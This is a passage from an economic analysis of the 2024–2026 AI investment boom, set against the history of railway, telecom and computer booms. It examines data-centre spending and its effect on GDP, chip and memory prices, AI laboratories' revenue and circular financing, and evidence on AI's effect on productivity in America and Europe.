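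Some of the unused fibre was justified. Most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench, so it makes sense to lay spare strands while the ground is open. Odlyzko thought the glut would take a long time to absorb because traffic was "only" doubling each year. He also expected the main bottleneck to move to the connections between the network and customers' buildings, which more long-distance cable could not fix.

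Customers kept using the technology after the crash. The heaviest users of IT added more to national productivity growth than they had during the boom, while the suppliers added less. Investors were right that the internet would matter, as British railway investors had been about trains, but they overestimated how much the companies that built it would earn.

### Perez's two phases

The economist Carlota Perez made this sequence into a general theory in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides the spread of each major technology into two phases. In the installation phase, financiers pay for new infrastructure in a growing frenzy that ends in a crash. In the deployment phase, usually after governments have reformed the rules, companies throughout the economy put the infrastructure to productive use. British railways fit the theory well, since most of their productivity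 gain came after the crash, and so do the gains among American computer users after 2000.

Critics object that the phases fit because Perez chose the dates afterwards. With electricity, for example, productivity in American factories surged from 1919, ten years before the crash, whereas the theory would put the surge after it. Perez avoids this problem by assigning electricity to an earlier wave of steel and heavy engineering that began in the 1870s, and treats the 1920s as the installation phase of oil, cars and mass production. That reading is defensible, but someone living in 1925 could not have known which wave they were in.

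The crash of 2000 seemed to mark the end of the installation phase for computers. After the financial crisis of 2008, Perez described the internet boom and the credit boom that followed it as two stages of a single bubble, which put the turning point several years later. A crash also does not guarantee a deployment phase. Most biotechnology shares lost three-quarters of their value in the second half of the 1980s, and American productivity growth stayed low until the middle of the next decade.

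## AI's suppliers: investment, prices and revenue

American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them began to climb above its earlier trend in mid-2024, about a year and a half after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.3 percent of GDP above that trend, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Outside the stock market, this is AI's clearest effect on economic data. The increase is easy to misread because most of the equipment is imported and AI's suppliers are often one another's customers.

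### Measuring the spending

The most widely quoted figures come from companies' own accounts. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*). Together that is as much as $740 billion, or 80 percent more than in 2025.

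Some of this money is unrelated to AI. In a Federal Reserve staff note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that Amazon, the largest spender, also invests heavily in warehouses and delivery. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment. That total includes purchases from years ago, so the AI share of its current spending is probably higher. On the other hand, the big technology firms' accounts understate the buildout because the firms increasingly lease data centres, and the landlords record the construction. The accounts also include buildings in other countries, so the totals are not directly comparable with American GDP.

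Official series cover spending inside the United States. The Census Bureau's figures on data-centre construction move early because companies must build data centres before filling them with servers, but the figures exclude the servers, which make up most of a data centre's value. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measures investment in computers and related equipment, which includes servers but also ordinary office computers. The Federal Reserve's index of semiconductor production covers only American factories, so filling a data centre with Taiwanese chips barely changes it.

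To isolate the effect of AI, economists usually extend the trend from before 2023 and attribute anything above it to AI. Furman puts all spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year, which is nearly twice his figure for the spending above trend. Soto and colleagues warn that the method may become less reliable over time, because other changes after 2022 also affect what companies would have bought without AI.

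Another approach is to add up announced projects, as Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) do in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper the Federal Reserve published in November 2026. The figures here come from a Chinese news report on the paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). Plans for new American data centres came to more than $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. In the middle scenario, the projects that companies had announced by May 2026 would bring data-centre investment to more than $880 billion a year by the end of 2027.

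Companies may not build everything they announce. Some gas turbines, which can power data centres, now take more than five years to arrive, up from two, and some local governments have restricted projects because of the electricity and water they need. In the 1840s, British railway companies did not build all the lines Parliament had authorised.

### From spending to GDP

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending and subtracting imports, because the spending totals include foreign goods. Suppose firms in an economy with a GDP of $10,000 a quarter start building data centres. They spend $100 in the first quarter, including $60 on imported chips. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $60, and GDP rises by $40, or 0.4 percent.

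In the GDP accounts, data centres added 1 percent through investment and subtracted 0.6 percent through imports. The subtraction only removes foreign goods already counted in investment, so it does not mean that the imports reduced GDP. If firms had not bought the chips, investment and imports would both have been lower.

Estimates of AI's actual effect vary about as widely. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI-related investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent American growth. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites a calculation by the firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 points off growth in the third quarter of 2026. It concludes that AI investment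 was holding the economy back, which is the mistake in the example.

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn on Econbrowser, shows that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth that quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted, so the net contribution was close to zero. But Chinn left out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic work, so the true contribution was probably somewhat larger.

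Timing can also distort the net figure. If a firm imports $60 of chips in one quarter and installs them in the next, the chips first count as inventories:

| | Quarter 1: chips arrive | Quarter 2: firm installs them |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in computers | 0 | +$60 |
| Change in inventories | +$60 | −$60 |
| Imports | −$60 | 0 |
| Effect on GDP | 0 | 0 |

Suppose $60 of imported chips arrive in one quarter and are installed in the next. Counting only computer investment and imports, AI appears to cut GDP by $60 and then raise it by $60, although the true effect is zero in both quarters because changes in inventories offset the other two. This may have happened in 2026. James Hamilton's Econbrowser post on the first estimate for the third quarter, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), found that the biggest difference from the previous quarter was a rise in inventories. Some of that rise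 may have been imported chips awaiting installation. Companies also bought some power equipment for data centres early, to avoid a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products that was due to take effect on 4 December.

Economists also disagree about how much of the spending goes abroad. Carollo and colleagues estimate about half, so $100 of spending adds about $50 to GDP. Furman assumes 75 percent, based on import shares of about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction, so $100 adds $25. Furman thinks the trade data could justify a higher share.

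Soto and colleagues count data centres, computers, software and power facilities as AI investment, then subtract part of net imports of computers and parts. They subtract only part because some imported computers go to households, and the trade figures do not separate these. The fraction they subtract is the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. Businesses probably buy more than that fraction of imported computers, so this method may subtract too little. By this measure, AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth between the start of 2025 and early 2026, but the net contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter.

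Spending also has to keep rising to add to growth. If the firms in the example spend $100 again in the second quarter, GDP stays at $10,040 and data centres contribute nothing to growth. Morgan Stanley expects capital spending by the large cloud companies and their newer rivals to rise from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028, 金融界 reports. The increase in 2028 would be less than a sixth of the increase in 2027.

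Furman also ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the buildout, and estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. That is about a quarter of the extra spending, which was 1.3 percent of GDP, as the import share would suggest. Over a little more than two years, it comes to about 0.15 percentage points of growth a year. The estimate leaves out any productivity gains and depends on one model, as Furman acknowledges.

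Some of the spending may also have replaced other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, cites widespread reports that businesses in parts of the country could not find construction workers, and blames the AI boom for drawing labour and materials away from other projects. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also describes weaker housing investment as offsetting the data-centre boom for now. High interest rates were also hurting housing and offices, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

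### Chip and memory prices

Computer prices fell for decades, but the AI boom has reversed this. Baker reports that the price of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Prices also rose for memory chips, data storage and circuit boards, according to the Federal Reserve paper. In the year to March 2026, prices rose nearly 8 percent in a consumer goods category that includes video, audio and computing equipment, after falling about 3 percent a year over the previous three years. Software makers may have contributed by passing on the cost of new AI features. Carollo and colleagues conclude that these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation.

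When prices rise, supplier industries' revenue grows faster than their output. If a company spends 20 percent more on servers that cost 13 percent more, it gets only about 6 percent more servers, but the server maker's revenue still rises 20 percent.

Rising prices also make the suppliers' productivity harder to measure. Oliner and Sichel inferred the productivity growth of computer makers in the 1990s from falling prices. The same method applied to 2026 would imply that computer makers were becoming less efficient, which is unlikely. Prices have more likely risen because data centres need more memory than factories can make, which lets manufacturers charge more. Fast measured productivity growth among suppliers was the first clear sign of the computer era, and a shortage can hide that sign when demand is strongest.

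The cost of raw computing power has kept falling. Soto and colleagues reproduce data from the research group Epoch AI showing that each new generation of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems, has cost much less per unit of computing and per unit of memory speed. This is compatible with rising computer prices, because better chip designs and a shortage of memory can occur together. The official price index is adjusted for quality, and if that adjustment has missed some of the improvement in servers, prices have risen less than the index shows and real investment has grown more.

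For memory, Soto and colleagues suggest watching South Korea's export prices, since the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. They do not publish a series for the price of using AI. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, but large customers negotiate private rates, and a better model may need fewer tokens. If an old model costs $1 per million tokens and needs 10 million for a task, while a new one costs $3 per million and needs 2 million, the price per token triples but the cost of the task falls from $10 to $6.

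### What the AI laboratories earn

Revenue is closer to actual use than investment is, because customers have to buy the service. The usual measure is annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. In late September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself had indicated the higher figure.

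OpenAI's sales had not collapsed. Only the higher figure counted sales through partners in full. Suppose a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company, which keeps $40 and passes $60 to the laboratory. The laboratory can report either $100 of revenue and a $40 cost, or $60 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way, but its reported revenue is two-thirds higher under the first method.

Anthropic's revenue was about level with that of OpenAI, its main rival, when both were counted in the same way. Anthropic, whose figures became public when it applied to sell shares on the stock market, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $68 billion a year, compared with $50 billion for OpenAI, but Anthropic counts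 partner sales in full. The comparison also uses a whole quarter for Anthropic and a single month for OpenAI.

Fast revenue growth has not brought steady profits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss. The loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to $5 billion of computing capacity obtained on short-term contracts.

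The laboratories are also growing inside an industry that statisticians usually treat as a user of technology. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's industry code as 7372, packaged software. Carollo and colleagues find that firms producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Software publishers belong to the information industry, so growth at the laboratories can look like a gain among AI's users.

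### When suppliers pay their customers

AI companies buy so much from one another that a single payment can appear several times in their accounts. By October 2026, Anthropic had agreed to buy at least $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. Suppose users pay a cloud company $100 for an AI lab's models. The cloud company keeps a $20 commission, and the lab then pays it $60 for computing. If the lab counts partner sales in full, it reports $100 of revenue, and the cloud company reports $80 from the commission and computing. Together they report $180 of revenue from $100 of user spending. GDP avoids this double counting because it subtracts what firms buy from one another.

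Chip makers also finance the companies that buy their chips. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed data centres with Nvidia's systems. Two months later, Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips.

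Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the chip maker's own chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make, so the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, and holds $10 billion of the laboratory's shares, before any user has paid for anything. If the laboratory finds enough customers, the shares may be a good investment. If it fails, the chip maker has given away its chips and made no real profit. The chips count as investment in national statistics in both cases.

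This kind of financing is reasonable when a customer is growing quickly and banks are reluctant to lend. But it makes chip sales weaker evidence of demand, because an optimistic seller provides some of the money. Telecom equipment sales in 1999 were similarly weak evidence because they depended on exaggerated forecasts of internet traffic.

Outside lenders are also taking on more of the risk. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI buildout* (Brookings, 2026) estimates that data centres could require investment of 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, with a growing share of the money coming through forms of debt that hide the true risk. In November 2026, Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes tied to SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. EconoTimes reports that the money will buy Nvidia chips and other hardware, with leases expected to begin when the equipment arrives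 in early to mid-2027. Apollo, which employs Slok, therefore has a financial interest in the boom whose contribution to growth he estimated.

### Expected demand and realised gains

Suppliers' spending is evidence of what they expect users to buy. Companies that plan to spend $740 billion in a year clearly expect a very large market, and their plans are more informative than their speeches because their money is at stake. But the spending is a flawed forecast of total demand. A Federal Reserve note described by EconoTimes suggests that companies may spend heavily because they expect the winner to take most of the market.

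If five companies compete for a market worth $500 billion to the winner, and each thinks it has a 30 percent chance of winning, each can justify spending up to $150 billion. Together they may spend $750 billion. Even if all five forecast the market's size correctly, they could lose money as a group, because their chances of winning cannot add up to 150 percent.

In autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of about $118 billion a year, about a seventh of the $840 billion a year being spent on data centres and equipment. The comparison is rough, because the data centres also serve other companies and other kinds of computing, and buildings last for decades. Even so, much of the investment depends on future sales. By early November, Anthropic alone had committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

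Even current revenue is weak evidence of whether users are gaining. A company that pays $1 million a year for AI adds that amount to a laboratory's annual sales whether its staff finish twice as much work or never use it. Slok, who thinks AI investment is driving growth, also said that AI bills were reducing profit margins at some American companies and that AI had not yet shown up as a source of productivity growth.

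## AI's users: productivity by industry and for the whole economy

American labour productivity has grown 2 to 2.5 percent a year since 2022, compared with about 1.5 percent before the pandemic. It has grown fastest in the information industry, which includes both AI suppliers and AI users. Economists disagree about whether AI caused the national pickup, because the pickup began before many firms were using AI and has so far come more from investment than from growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

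### How much firms use AI

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, reports from Census Bureau data that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The OECD (2026) quotes a figure of around 78 percent for November 2025, which weights firms by number of employees, and large firms are more likely to use AI. If the 18 largest firms in an economy of 100 firms used AI and employed 78 percent of the workers, both figures would be right. Surveys also define AI differently and ask different people. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries found that 69 percent of businesses used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

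These figures include firms that use AI only a little. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that deep adoption among the largest listed American companies rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 5.7 percent in 2025, with technology companies accounting for two-thirds of the 2025 figure. It finds no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee.

Surveys of workers measure AI's effects more directly. In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?*. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI was saving 2.3 percent of all the hours Americans worked, including the hours of people who did not use it. Labour earns roughly 60 percent of national income, so if workers turned all the saved time into extra output, output would be about 1.4 percent higher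 (0.6 × 2.3). The true gain is probably smaller, since people may overestimate the time they save or spend it on something less useful.

### The information industry

Output per worker in the American information industry rose 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.17 percent in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). This gap overstates what is new, because the industry was growing fast long before ChatGPT. Its output per worker rose an average of 7.68 percent a year over 2010–26, so about 6 points of the latest year's growth were unusual.

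The industry has only 1.8 percent of American jobs, but the data behind the St. Louis Fed's chart imply that each of its workers produced about $585,000 a year in early 2024, at constant prices, compared with $143,000 for the average worker. On that basis, the industry accounts for about 7 percent of national output, and an extra 6 percentage points of growth in the industry would add about 0.4 points to national growth.

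Some of that gain belongs to AI's suppliers. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in the Kansas City Fed study *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, broke the industry into parts and found that its contribution to national productivity had shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications towards publishing and data processing. Publishing includes the AI laboratories, and data processing includes the companies that rent out computing power.

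Suppliers can raise output per worker without their staff using AI. Suppose a cloud company with 1,000 employees opens a data centre that needs 50 more, and sells 40 percent more computing. Its output per worker rises by a third, only because it owns more machines. This is capital deepening, which provided more than half of the information industry's labour productivity growth in 2024. The St. Louis Fed's figures do not separate this growth from the gains publishers or phone companies make by using AI.

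### Comparing industries

A broader test is whether productivity has done better in the industries that use AI more. Economists have run it in two ways. The first compares each industry's AI use with its recent productivity growth. Çakır Melek and Miller do this, as does Davis in the Dallas Fed article *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*. The second compares AI use with the change since before the pandemic in each industry's contribution to national productivity growth. An industry's contribution is its growth rate multiplied by its size. Çakır Melek and Miller use this method too, as does Li in the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). So does Chad Syverson, one of the economists who described the productivity J-curve, in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), published by the Economic Innovation Group.

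| | What the study compares with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Çakır Melek and Miller | Growth, late 2023 to mid-2025 | Positive link; AI use accounts for 19% of the variation |
| Davis | Growth since the start of 2024 | Positive link |
| Çakır Melek and Miller | Change in contribution since 2010–19 | Almost no link; AI use accounts for 3% of the variation |
| Syverson | Change in contribution, 2007–19 to 2019–25 | Positive link, but weak enough to be chance |
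| Li | Change in contribution, 2006–19 to 2024–25 | Larger rise in professional services, but not in information, finance or education |

Tests on growth rates show a clear link between AI use and productivity. In the Kansas City Fed's data, productivity typically grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in an industry where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. But growth after 2023 can't show what AI added, because the industries that use more AI may already have been growing faster. If output per worker grew 7 percent a year in software and 1 percent a year in restaurants, both before and after AI arrived, a test on recent growth would still show a strong link, because software firms use more AI than restaurants.

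Soto and colleagues group American industries by AI exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. Productivity has grown fastest in the most exposed group, which consists of information, finance, and professional and business services, but growth in every group has been fairly steady. If AI were driving the difference, the gap in growth rates should be widening.

The tests on contributions deal with this problem but cover only a few broad industries, so one unusual case can hide a pattern. Retailing's contribution rose sharply although few shops report using AI. When Syverson leaves retailing out, the link between AI use and the rise in contributions becomes more than twice as strong. Syverson admits that this is statistically risky. Dropping an industry because it does not fit the theory is hard to justify, especially as manufacturing's contribution also rose more than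 information's despite lower AI use.

Growth has also come from a narrow part of the economy. Çakır Melek and Miller used a Harberger chart, which shows how widely growth is spread by adding up industries' contributions from smallest to largest. Between mid-2022 and mid-2025, the running total stayed below zero for about the first 64 percent of the economy, then climbed to 2.5 percent a year. In 2010–19 the total reached only 1.2 percent, but the gains were more evenly spread. The four largest contributors were the same in both periods (retailing, information, professional services and property), and their contributions nearly doubled on average.

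Davis's figures also show that the gains are concentrated in a few industries. Labour productivity in information, finance and professional services grew 3.7 percent a year from the start of 2024, compared with 1.7 percent in the rest of the economy. These industries account for 16 percent of hours worked and 40 percent of the national productivity gain. Elsewhere, growth has been slowing since 2023. In the late 1990s, by contrast, the industries that used computers heavily made up more than half the economy, and their contribution to growth rose by about 0.8 percentage points.

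### What finance chiefs report

Asking firms directly avoids having to infer AI's effect from industry totals. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. They measured AI's effect on labour productivity in two ways. They asked executives how much AI had raised output per worker, and they also asked how much it had changed the firm's revenue and headcount, then subtracted the headcount change from the revenue change.

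| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in output per worker that executives reported | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by their answers on revenue and headcount | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Suppose AI lets a law office finish its work 2 percent faster, and the lawyers use the spare time to check contracts more carefully. The finance chief may report that output per worker has risen 2 percent, but the office bills the same amount and employs the same people, so the gain implied by revenue and headcount is zero. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between the two measures mostly reflects delays in turning better work into sales. In each sector, the gain reported for 2025 is about the same as the gain that revenue and headcount imply for 2026, which fits a one-year lag in sales. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, and executives who have just paid for AI may be too hopeful about it.

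The gains were also uneven across firms and industries. The median firm's answers implied no gain in 2025, and about four in ten firms had not invested in AI that year. In finance the implied gain was about 0.8 percent, twice the gain in manufacturing or low-skill services.

Revenue gains at individual firms do not always add up to a national gain. If AI helps one insurer win customers from another, the first insurer's revenue per worker rises, but the industry sells no more insurance. The gains in the survey were most closely linked to developing new products and reaching customers better, both of which can take business from rivals.

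Capital deepening accounted for only about 15 percent of the implied gain, mainly because many firms subscribe to AI services rather than buying equipment. Capital deepening can still be large for the country as a whole, because the data centres behind those subscriptions count as capital.

### The argument over the national figures

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the J-curve, argued in February 2026 that AI's productivity gains had begun to appear, as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Statisticians had cut their estimate of the jobs that American employers added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP kept growing at a healthy pace. From these figures, Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had risen about 2.7 percent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. He saw this as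 the start of a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve, but cautioned that confirming the trend would take several more periods of growth. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, moved towards Brynjolfsson's view in March, after a large upward revision to the national figures.

Official estimates put labour productivity growth in 2025 at 2.2 percent in private business outside farming and, according to the OECD, 1.7 percent for the whole economy. Both are lower than Brynjolfsson's estimate, though still good. Growth then sped up in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of growth over the year to that quarter, and a December revision raised it to 2.4 percent. The same revision raised the quarter's annualised growth from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter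 worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The 2.4 percent is the better guide because quarterly figures vary so much, and it is close to the average since 2023.

Syverson objects to crediting AI with the recent pickup in productivity growth mainly because of the timing. By his figures, growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s to about 2.2 percent from mid-2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI investment was still tiny compared with the economy. In the same period Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusually high rate, which could have moved workers to more productive firms. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

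This shows that AI did not start the acceleration, though it may be sustaining it now. Syverson accepts this and thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts. Four years of an extra 0.7 points of growth a year would make output per hour about 3 percent higher than on the old trend. The time that workers say AI saves them could account for at most about half of that gain, and only if none of the saved time was wasted.

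### Other explanations for the pickup

One possibility is that firms hired too many people after the pandemic and have since let them go. If a company has 110 employees and needs only 100, cutting the other 10 raises output per worker by 10 percent, but only once. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, whom Ma also quotes, thinks over-hiring explains the earlier job cuts in information and communications technology. The cuts have continued while those industries boomed, which Brown takes as a sign that AI is contributing a lot. The continued cuts are good evidence that over-hiring isn't the full explanation, but booming data centres can also raise output without extra staff, as in the cloud company above.

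Employers across the economy added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026. If output grows 2 percent and hours do not grow, output per hour has to grow 2 percent, but this arithmetic does not explain why output keeps growing. Slow hiring does not necessarily mean that AI is replacing workers. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) pointed out in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that the labour force had also barely grown over the past year. Unemployment has stayed close to 4.1 percent since late 2024, which suggests that the supply of and demand for workers slowed together.

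Slow hiring can also raise productivity by changing the mix of workers. When employers stop recruiting beginners, their workforce becomes more experienced on average, so measured output per hour rises even though nobody has become better at the job. AI may be causing some of this, since Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that it is reducing the hiring of young workers.

Li's estimates for American business show how much each source has contributed. The first row is in percent a year and the others are in percentage points. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, which is mostly changes in workers' skills and experience:

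| | 2005–22 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| More capital, and harder use of workers and equipment | about 0.7 | 1.3 |
| TFP | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Remainder | about 0.3 | 0.5 |

Investment and higher utilization account for about 0.6 points of the one-point pickup in productivity growth, and TFP for only 0.2. In 1996–2004, when computers were spreading, TFP grew 2 percent a year. Some of the extra capital is AI equipment, so AI probably contributes to the pickup, but mainly through companies' spending on it. The contribution from higher utilization is less likely to last because it depends on strong demand.

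The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) measures the same split with a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth. Using data through 2025, the model estimates a 57 percent chance that the economy is in a fast period based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on TFP. The two measures also diverged from mid-1996, early in the computer boom, and the model could not yet detect the boom when run on data ending in 1997.

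Syverson, however, says that TFP shows the same acceleration as labour productivity. The disagreement probably comes from how each side treats increases in how hard firms work their staff and machines. The San Francisco Fed removes this effect from TFP, while ordinary TFP figures include it. The OECD, for example, puts American TFP growth at 1.4 percent a year in 2023–24, well above Li's 0.7 for a slightly longer period. Whether AI's users have become more efficient therefore depends partly on the size of this effect, which nobody observes directly. In 2000 Gordon dismissed the computer boom with a similar argument about temporary demand, and the next recession proved him wrong. The present pickup has not yet been through a recession.

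The J-curve may also be lowering recorded TFP, which would help explain why the gains are hard to find. But it would explain any disappointing figure equally well, so it is not evidence that the gains exist.

### Why Europe shows little

Labour productivity in the European Union grew 0.2 percent in 2024 and 1.4 percent in 2025, according to the OECD, compared with 1.2 percent a year in 2010–19. Official statistics quoted in *The Agentic Economy* (2026) show that 13.5 percent of European firms used AI in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025, close to the 18 percent that the Census Bureau found in America, although the surveys are not strictly comparable. Europeans seem to use AI less intensively than Americans. Bick and colleagues estimate that it saved 1.4 percent of working hours in Europe, against 2.3 percent in the United States.

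Davis compared countries to test whether AI was behind the strong growth of exposed industries in America. In this test, an industry has the same AI exposure in America and Europe, because exposure depends on what AI can do. Davis found no link between exposure and recent productivity growth in the EU as a whole, but the link was stronger in countries where people used Anthropic's Claude more. Relative to a world average of 1, Claude use per working-age person was 3.69 in America, 1.85 in the EU and 1.79 in Germany, where exposed industries did poorly. The link in America is about as strong as the pattern across European countries would predict from its Claude use.

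This is better evidence than a comparison within one country, because it suggests that exposed industries need to use AI before they grow faster. But Claude is only one company's product, and countries with strong software and finance industries may use more of it because those industries were already doing well. Davis calls the result a correlation.

Bick and colleagues find that industries with higher AI adoption grew faster by about the same amount in Europe and America. This and Davis's apparently conflicting result can both be true, because Bick and colleagues measure actual adoption, while Davis measures exposure, or what AI could do. If German accountants could use AI but mostly don't, exposure will not predict productivity growth in Germany, though adoption still might. Bick and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the faster growth. Their industry figures run from 2022 to 2024,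 when few firms were using AI much, so some fast-growing industries were probably just the first to adopt it.

The OECD cites a study of 12,000 firms in the 27 EU countries, which found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent in the short run. If the extra 6.5 percent of firms that adopted AI in 2025 were of average size and each gained 4 percent, EU productivity would rise by about 0.26 percent. That is a useful gain for one year, but it would be hard to detect in the aggregate data, because productivity growth rose by 1.2 points between 2024 and 2025 for all reasons combined.

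Other problems have held Europe back. Firms in countries such as Austria and France kept their workers through a weak economy, which lowered output per hour. Germany has invested little in knowledge and been slow to adopt digital technology, and Chinese competition has hurt European carmakers. Silicon Continent stresses management and incentives, and points out that output per hour rose 85 percent in America between 1995 and 2025 but only 29 percent in the eurozone. Most of that gap opened before generative AI existed, so AI can't explain the whole American lead. But European services responded slowly to computers, so they may be slow with AI too.

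### Two forecasts from one formula

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, forecast how much AI would raise American TFP over ten years. They used the same formula, which multiplies four numbers: the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do, the fraction of those tasks where using AI would pay, the average cost saving on them, and labour's share of the value of the work. The inputs come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*:

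| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Fraction where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |
| **TFP gain per year, in percentage points** | **0.07** | **0.68** |

Acemoglu's result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066. Aghion and Bunel's inputs are each at most three times Acemoglu's, but their forecast is ten times higher because the inputs are multiplied together. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. In a 2026 paper, Anton Korinek and colleagues applied a similar formula to three scenarios and got total gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent over the six years to 2030.

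It is not yet possible to tell from measured TFP whether Acemoglu's forecast or Aghion and Bunel's is more accurate. Li estimates that TFP has grown 0.2 percentage points a year faster since 2023 than in 2005–22. That increase is between the two forecasts, but there is no way to tell how much of it is due to AI. The official TFP growth rate also fell by more between 2024 and 2025 than the gap between the two annual forecasts.

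The survey evidence makes Acemoglu's forecast look too low. If workers turned half of the time they say AI saves into output, the gain would already be about 0.7 percent, as much as Acemoglu expected over the whole decade. The finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues gave answers that imply an average TFP gain of about 0.5 percent in 2025 alone, closer to Aghion and Bunel's pace. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, and the executives' TFP figure is based on revenue, so it may include higher prices and customers won from rivals.

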